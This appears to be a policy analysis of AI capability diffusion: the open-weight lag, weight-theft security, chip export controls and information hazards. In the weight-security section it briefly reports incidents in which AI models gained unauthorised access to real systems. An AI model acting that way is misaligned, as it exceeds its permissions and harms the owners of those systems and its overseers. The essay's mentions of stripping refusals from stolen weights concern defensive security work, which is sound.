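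It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a narrower cyber gap in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterwards.

### Why the lag is not a forecast

All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open-weight model. Someone estimating how long a new closed model's safeguards will last needs to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

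Let *F*(*t*) be the score of the best closed model at time *t*, and *O*(*t*) the score of the best open-weight one. The measured lag *b* and the wait ahead *w* satisfy

*O*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *b*)

*O*(*t* + *w*) = *F*(*t*)

*b* and *w* are equal if both scores rise steadily at the same rate. For example, if both gain one point a month and the open-weight model is four points behind, *b* and *w* are both four months. If a new closed model then jumps six points above the trend, *b* is still four months, because today's open-weight model still matches the closed model of four months ago. But *w* rises to ten months, because the open-weight model has ten points to gain at the old pace. The measured lag therefore doesn't reflect the increased value of the safeguards on the new model.

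AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months is based on older models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

Models with public weights have since repeated part of these results. Besides GLM-5.3's result on exploits, the testing company Vals found in November that a DeepSeek model with public weights met 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, while an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get through one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 objectives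 in that scenario, and DeepSeek's met 21.

The ability to carry out long attacks seems to spread more slowly than single skills such as exploit-building. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5. Safeguards on the best closed models may therefore keep protecting against automated attacks on whole networks for some time after they stop protecting against exploit-building.

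How soon open-weight models match closed ones also depends on whether developers choose to release their models' weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. If other leading Chinese developers did the same, open-weight models would take longer to catch up, even though the capability had already spread from US companies to Chinese ones.

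For planning, a reasonable first guess is that safeguards on a new closed model protect against a particular cyber skill for four to seven months. This estimate could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

### What is known about biology

The cyber lags may not hold for biology, and there is little direct evidence. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks, but this comes third-hand, from a TechCrunch story cited by The Next Web. SaferAI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or an attack.

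CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than US models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show whether GLM-5.2 could help an attacker. A model could do badly on this test of safeguards by giving long, confident answers that are wrong and useless to an attacker.

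In Moonshot's results on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash all scored within about three points of the best closed model. If the gap were as small for dangerous work, safeguards on closed models would already protect very little. But Moonshot published the comparison itself, and a score on a general biology test does not show how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' biological ability would "soon" be enough to do harm. If he is right, the capability that matters most has not yet fully appeared, so nobody can have measured how fast it spreads.

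### Protections built into the weights

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can use only protections that are built into them. Refusal training is one such protection, but it hides an ability the model still has. The alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn the ability.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from its practice environments for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Moonshot published the weights on the model-sharing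 site Hugging Face on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model could still do most of the test's tasks. K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. One plausible explanation is that finding and exploiting flaws depends largely on understanding code, and Moonshot wanted a model that understands code well. Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, as in parts of biology, but a result on hacking can't show whether it does.

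How long such filtering lasts matters as much as how well it works at first. In principle it should last longer than refusal training, because an attacker would have to supply the knowledge the model never learned, which takes skill and suitable material. Moonshot's two scores describe only the model as released. They do not measure how much of the lost ability later training would restore, or how well the model performs when a user or a connected tool provides the missing information. AISI says that no current approach to open-weight models guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk.

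Even a perfectly durable filter offers less protection when attackers can use another model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same Moonshot test, according to IT之家, so an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download DeepSeek's model instead. Filtering took away 9.5 points, but switching models leaves the attacker fewer than five points below the unfiltered score. Filtering would protect much more if every leading open-weight developer did it.

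There are signs that China is starting to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft might also restrict overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". If the rules take effect and cover downloadable weights, filtering out dangerous capabilities would no longer depend on each Chinese company's goodwill.

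Moonshot's own standard is looser, as it aims only to avoid publishing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that frontier includes the best closed models. A company could meet this standard and still publish a model only slightly less capable than the best closed models, which would make the safeguards on those models nearly worthless.

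## Why must model weights be secured before they are stolen, and for how long does it matter?

A closed model's safeguards can last until open-weight models match its capabilities, but only if nobody outside the company gets a copy of the weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can.

### Why a theft cannot be undone

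In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key had given access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic could shut off access because the contractors were using its copy of the model. It could not have done so if they had taken the weights and run their own copy.

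*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of this at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

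The developer may also never notice a theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most skilled groups go undiscovered for years. A developer that learned of a theft two years later could not even warn people in time, because open-weight models would probably have already matched the stolen one.

RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. The two are Meta's Llama, in 2023, and a model from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

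### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked the experts which attackers could carry out each one. It used their answers to define five security levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
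|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor login | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on staff devices | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
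| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when serving users | 8 |

A company cannot make up for a security gap in one place by spending more in another. If a spare copy of the weights is on a less secure system, a thief can take that copy however well the company guards the main one.

RAND thought AI companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up programmes to detect disloyal staff. But RAND wrote in 2024 that the highest security level, SL5, was "currently not possible", and that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and install. Some of those measures depended on hardware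 that did not yet exist.

The five years are an example, not a careful forecast. The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels than the lower ones. A few thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where developers stood in 2026

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard aimed to protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, by about ten other groups with state-level resources, or by employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 may protect less than SL3 despite the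 matching number.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarizing the company's 186-page document, says that states and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope and that Anthropic believed no frontier developer could yet stop them. The company listed ten controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and allowing staff devices to run only software approved in advance. It redacted caveats on six of the controls, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

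Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder, for three reasons. First, it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Second, attackers' tools are improving faster than defences, because AI models are getting better at hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's own models, running without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems. Third, theft becomes more attractive as companies close the other routes to a model's abilities. One such route is distillation, which six China-based firms used on a large scale against US models, according to the US agencies cited in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

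Anthropic recommends stronger security than ASL-3 for the industry. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy names RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. SL4 is meant to stop most ordinary state operations, which ASL-3 is not meant to stop.

Less is public about the other developers. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own impression and that no company had said so publicly. *Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that the leading Chinese developers mostly have no weights to protect because they publish them. It also says that the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to turn SL5, the highest level, into a standard that companies could adopt.

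Several known break-ins in 2026 came through other companies. The contractors in April used a flaw in a data-collection platform. In October, people testing Anthropic's security got into its Slack through flaws in third-party products (Mowshowitz, thezvi, *AI #192*). That same month, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, the second time through a cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses but does not mention weights.

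As of November 2026, no theft of a leading developer's closed weights appears to have become public, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What preventing a theft is worth

For misuse by small groups, preventing a theft is worth the time between the theft and open-weight parity. After parity, a criminal who failed to steal the model can download an equivalent. Let *P* be the number of months from the end of training to parity, and *s* the month in which the theft would have happened. Stopping it prevents

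*P* − *s*

months of extra exposure, or none if *s* is later than *P*. If parity comes seven months after training, stopping a theft in month 1 prevents six months of exposure, while stopping one in month 6 prevents a single month.

A company has to protect a model's weights from the end of training, which can be well before release. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, measured between release dates, so a company that tests a model internally for two months before release has to protect its weights for six to nine months.

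The extra months matter most when defenders are using them. If a criminal group had stolen Mythos Preview in May 2026, it would have had about three months to build exploits before GLM-5.3 appeared, while the Glasswing partners were still repairing the flaws. A thief who posted the weights online would have done even more harm by giving everyone else the same three months.

A developer deciding how much to spend doesn't know when a thief might succeed, or whether one will. Suppose the chance of success is a small constant *h* each month. The chance of a theft at some point before parity is then about *hP*, and on average it happens halfway through, with *P*/2 months left. The expected extra exposure is therefore about

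*hP*²/2

If the chance of theft is 2% each month and open models reach parity after seven months, a thief gets an average of half a month's use of the stolen model before parity. If parity takes 14 months, the average is about two months, four times as much, because the thief has twice as long to steal the model and twice as long to use it afterwards. If parity takes only three months, the average is less than a tenth of a month. Weight security is therefore worth much more for capabilities that spread slowly, and it loses value quickly as the gap between closed and open models narrows.

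These windows are short compared with the time it takes to build security. If a developer starts RAND's urgent measures the day training ends, and they take a year, it will finish five months after parity in the seven-month example. To protect the model from the first day, the developer has to start at least a year before training ends. The most advanced measures may have to start five years before, when nobody can know what the model will be able to do. Even that is slightly late, because partly trained weights are on the training servers before training ends, and RAND counts those servers among the places where a model needs protection.

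Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the ASL-3 standard in place while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require it. Its next major model, Claude Opus 4, was the first it released under the standard.

Because the window is short, a defence that only slows a theft can be enough. Leading models are very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave a network slows copying. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief can copy a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro in six and a half days. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes 21 months, and even the heavily compressed version takes more than five months. By the time the thief has the whole model, an equal one may be free to download. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop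 thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

### Why the value outlasts parity

Security measures that come too late to protect one model can still protect the next. If a developer finishes a new leading model every four months, and each is worth protecting for seven months, it always has one or two models worth stealing. The same locked-down servers and staff checks protect all of them, so a year's work on security should be judged by its value across all the models that follow.

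Some models may also stay ahead of public models for longer than usual. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a stronger model that it does not currently plan to release. Outsiders cannot distil the model without access to it.

A rival state gains more from stealing model weights than a criminal group does. The group wants a fixed capability, such as building exploits, and a model it can download for free a few months later would work just as well. A rival state wants to reach the frontier, so stopping it means protecting whichever models are newest. A single theft lets the state match the leading company only until that company trains a better model. But if the state's hackers can stay inside the company's network for years, they can take each new model as it appears.

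The thief can also train the stolen model further. Besides removing its refusals, a state could train it on material that no public developer has, such as its own collection of secret software flaws. The state would avoid the large cost of training the original, and its version could stay ahead of open-weight models even after they matched the original. This training takes skilled staff and many chips, so criminals are a much smaller worry.

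However, protecting the weights would not by itself stop a state from building a frontier model. A state that learns how a model works can train its own version if it has the chips and the data. RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember and which many more employees need to know.

### The cost of heavy security

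Critics of heavy security argue that it slows research and is wasted if a rival publishes an equally good model. RAND largely agrees that it slows research, and expects significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience from SL4 upwards. Its experts disagreed most about the measures at these levels. Some thought the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

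A rough calculation shows how much security must lower the chance of theft to make up for slowing research. Suppose a developer leads a rival state by six months, and heavy security makes its research 10% slower. The developer loses 1.2 months of its lead every year, while a successful theft would erase all six months at once. On this measure alone, the security is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If it slows research by just 1%, the threshold is two points. Nobody knows the real chance of a theft, and people who want AI development to slow down would not see the delay as a drawback. Still, on these numbers, the least disruptive measures seem easy to justify, while the most disruptive ones seem justified only if a state poses a serious threat.

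The second objection holds for small groups. RAND itself says that securing copies of a model that is already public has no value, and that the right level of security depends partly on whether people can get the same capabilities elsewhere. If open-weight developers matched every closed model within weeks, keeping criminals away from the weights would achieve almost nothing. They haven't done so yet, and the gap could widen again, since Alibaba is withholding the weights of its flagship model and China is considering export limits. A company that cut its security because rivals were publishing strong models would need a year or more to rebuild it if those rivals stopped.

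The objection is weaker when the thief is a state that could train a stolen model further or use it to reach the frontier, since such a state benefits even when public models are only a few months behind. But developers cannot yet stop these attackers. The case for SL5 therefore depends on future models being valuable enough to justify a long and uncertain project. RAND advises companies to get each level working well before moving to the next, unless they will need the higher levels within a few years. It advises those companies to start the slowest parts of the higher levels now, alongside the basic ones.

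## What do chip export controls still achieve after stockpiling?

A state that cannot steal a frontier model may try to train its own, which takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep such chips from Chinese companies through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad without a government licence. These controls restrict new purchases but do not affect chips a country already has.

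### New chips and existing chips

Training depends on a stock, the total computing power a developer can use at once. An export control limits a flow, the amount of computing power that arrives each year. If a country starts year *t* with a stock *S*ₜ, then a year later it has

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *w*)*S*ₜ + *L* + *M* + *D*

where *w* is the share of chips that fail during the year, *L* is legal imports, *M* is smuggled chips and *D* is domestic production. Controls on finished chips reduce *L*. They also push up the price of banned chips, which makes smuggling more profitable and so tends to raise *M*. Only separate controls, on chipmaking machines and components, reduce *D*. Chips that a company rents abroad add to the computing power it can use without entering the country's stock at all.

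Export controls do little to restrict what happens to a chip after it is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can check who is using a chip and whether it has moved to another country, but provide no way to check.

A buyer who expects a ban has good reason to buy early. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips a year and learns that sales will stop in three months. If it buys 20,000 now, it has two years' supply. During that time, the ban only makes the company pay earlier and use older chips in the second year.

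### Chips made to fit under the limits

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Fast exchange matters because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips.

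Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the controls by designing weaker chips for China, including the H800 and later the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them designed to comply with the limits.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of data exchange, so slow data transfer no longer exempted a chip from the controls. It kept the existing limit on computing power, which is about 30% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. It also added a limit on "performance density" to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. Nvidia's H20 was within these limits as well.

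Several of the rules gave companies time to adjust. The later dates below come from *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) and Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

| Rule | Announced | Companies had to comply by |
|---|---|---|
| First chip limits | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 |
| Tighter chip limits | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 for most of the rules |
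| Memory and chipmaking equipment | 2 December 2024 | At once, or 31 December for some controls |
| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | 13 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 for most duties, but BIS never enforced it |

Buyers had more warning than these dates suggest. Once BIS had tightened the limits to catch one specially weakened chip, buyers could guess that the next one might be restricted too. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the US began to require a licence to export it. The requirement did not affect the chips already imported. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts their combined computing power at that of about 220,000 H100s.

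Stockpiled memory softened the effect of a US export control on Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, for about two years. Huawei's best chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. When BIS restricted this memory in December 2024, Huawei already had a large supply from the South Korean company Samsung. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of this supply, plus memory smuggled in 2025, would be enough for about 430,000 chips in 2026, more than a quarter of Huawei's output. It expects the stockpile to run out that year.

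### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide (290,000 to 1.6 million) because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central assumption is that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each seems to sell. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so many sellers advertise openly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three online marketplaces.

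Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. In the second case, reporters found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not all have gone to China.

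Trade records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Tighter controls also seem to encourage smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 ban made smuggling more attractive. Smuggled chips therefore replaced some of the lost legal imports, and they were often more powerful.

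### The reversals over the H20 and H200

The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, three months after imposing it, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the US, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic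 use.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies linked to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested. *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (Báo Quảng Ninh, 2026) reports this count from a congressional committee. An H200 has about the computing power of an H100, so these licences covered more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

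Most of those chips never arrived, and this time Beijing was the main obstacle. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

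By then Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad instead. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules. In November 2026 BIS took the position that its 2023 rule had already forbidden the practice.

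On 16 November BIS released a rule on rented chips. It requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before giving a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s' worth. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

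Unlike a limit on sales, the new rule can apply to chips that are already installed. It gives the US some control over those outside China, but only if data centres know who ultimately owns their customers. It does not affect chips inside China.

In late November 2026, the US still barred sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China, allowed licensed sales of the H200, and was moving to block access through rentals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips. The US could reverse course again, so buyers have reason to stockpile. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that is still legal to export. If the US later bans that chip too, the companies will still have any that were delivered before the ban.

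### How a stockpile ages

The leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5x a year in performance from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown at the same rate since 2024. Suppose a country has a stockpile equal to the largest cluster in the world and can add nothing to it. After *t* years the stockpile is worth

1 / 2.5ᵗ

of the largest cluster, which is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. If a tenth of the chips also fail each year, the figures fall to 36%, 13% and 5%. The 10% is only an assumption, but even a much higher failure rate would matter less than the growth of the frontier.

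Smuggled chips also become a smaller share of the world's stock as new chips are made. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled made up about 3% of that stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone should add about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, enough to double the stock, so the smuggled chips will make up no more than 1.5% by the end of the year.

Running models for users also takes up part of the stockpile. If this work needs 20% of the chips today and demand doubles every year, it will need 80% in two years, even before any chips fail. A company that can't buy more chips has to choose between meeting that demand and expanding its training. More efficient models would ease the problem, and so would moving this work to domestic chips. CNA cites a report that Beijing wants companies to make that move and keep scarce H200s for training. Huawei designed one version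 of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, for the part of this work that needs the least memory bandwidth.

So as a country's stockpile ages, controls become effective again at keeping it from matching the frontier. A country that could have matched the largest cluster in the first year cannot come close in the third, unless it finds new chips. How quickly it falls behind depends on how fast the largest cluster grows. If growth slowed to 1.5x a year, the stockpile would still equal 44% of the largest cluster after two years.

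The ageing of stockpiled chips does not stop their owner from reaching a fixed capability. If the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability falls 3x a year, a model that takes the whole stockpile to train today will take a ninth of that power in two years, when the owner will have lost perhaps a fifth of the chips. The new rental rule doesn't prevent this kind of catching up either. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A company could rent 750 H100s without exceeding the rule's threshold and repeat the run in about five months. The rule may keep Chinese companies from renting a frontier cluster, but they can still train a model that was near the frontier at the end of 2024.

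When chip sales grow 2.5x a year, the latest year's chips provide 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A year of strict controls therefore holds a rival back more than its earlier purchases help it, and a single lenient year can undo most of what earlier controls achieved. If all the H200s licensed by May 2026 had reached China, they would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output that year, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

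### Did the controls buy a lead?

The US has a large lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Part of the US lead comes from US companies spending far more on chips, but prices suggest that the controls also make a difference. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rental rule "sets everyone back in China", according to the Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

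The US lead in model capability is much smaller than its lead in chips. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail closed US models by only a few months on most measures, partly because catching up takes less computing power than leading. A tenfold advantage in chips therefore need not produce a long lead in capability, though without the controls the gap might have been even smaller or have closed entirely.

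The disputed case is DeepSeek, whose V3 model needed about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Critics of the controls argue that the company learned to train efficiently because it could not buy the best chips. Among other changes, V3 used a design that activates only part of the network for each token, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic. Josephson also attributes V3's performance to such improvements.

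But V3 is better evidence of the gap in the first controls than of the effect of strict ones, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. The comparison with Llama also exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency, since Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of computing power for a model of its ability. And efficiency saves money, so DeepSeek had a reason to pursue it even with unlimited chips. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the controls, but the case that they caused its efficiency is weak.

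Josephson argues that DeepSeek benefited most from methods that work best in large training runs, so a developer needs many chips to discover and test such methods. He expects controls to slow these discoveries without stopping progress altogether. If he is right, a chip shortage prevents China from making some discoveries as well as from doing some training runs, although China can still copy what others publish.

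Later Chinese models are even weaker evidence of how efficiently developers can work when chips are scarce. US officials have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that also suggest training on Blackwell chips. If the claims are true, these models show that Chinese developers can get around the controls, but they reveal much less about what those developers can do without advanced US chips.

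The other main criticism of the controls is that they gave China a chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that this worry helped persuade US officials to allow H200 sales, in the hope that Chinese companies would rely less on Huawei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had an obvious interest in selling to China, warned that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the US if DeepSeek tuned its models to Huawei's chips, as Feng reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models*. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after the H20 restriction. This happened largely because official Nvidia exports had paused, so Huawei's lead in a smaller market doesn't show that it replaced the lost supply.

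The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the US sells. Events in 2026 support this, as Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips Washington offered and urged companies to use domestic ones. China still wanted its own chips when the US was willing to sell, though refusing to sell may have strengthened that wish.

How many chips China can produce depends more on the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis considers China on track to make enough processors for a large domestic market, perhaps tens of millions a year if its factories made nothing else. But a processor without fast memory is of limited use for training, and Epoch AI considers memory the tighter constraint. It estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this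 share could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run and finding little evidence that the performance gaps they create last. For AI chips specifically, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. Both can be right, because a gap that closes in the 2030s would still cover several generations of frontier models. Until then, controls on chipmaking machines and memory are probably more useful than controls on finished chips, since a machine can keep producing new chips for years after a stockpiled chip has fallen behind the frontier.

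## Why can published hazardous findings not be withdrawn?

A journal can retract a paper and delete its own copy, but readers keep their copies and what they learned from them. A published method also still works ten years later, whereas a stockpiled chip falls behind as better chips arrive. Keeping a finding secret therefore protects people until it is first disclosed, but does little after that.

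In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general concept, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be enough to guide a capable team. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts are most useful for doing harm.

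A published finding can become more dangerous with age. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises scientists to consider future hazards as well as present ones, because a technique needed to misuse a finding may soon get much cheaper. For example, the cost of ordering synthetic genes fell about 250-fold in ten years, according to *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018). Genetic sequences that were of little use to an attacker when published may be more useful now.

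### What imitators learn from the news alone

An imitator who knows that something is possible no longer risks spending years on an impossible goal. This is one reason AI developers need fewer resources to catch up than to lead. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb, whose demonstration alone made imitation more likely.

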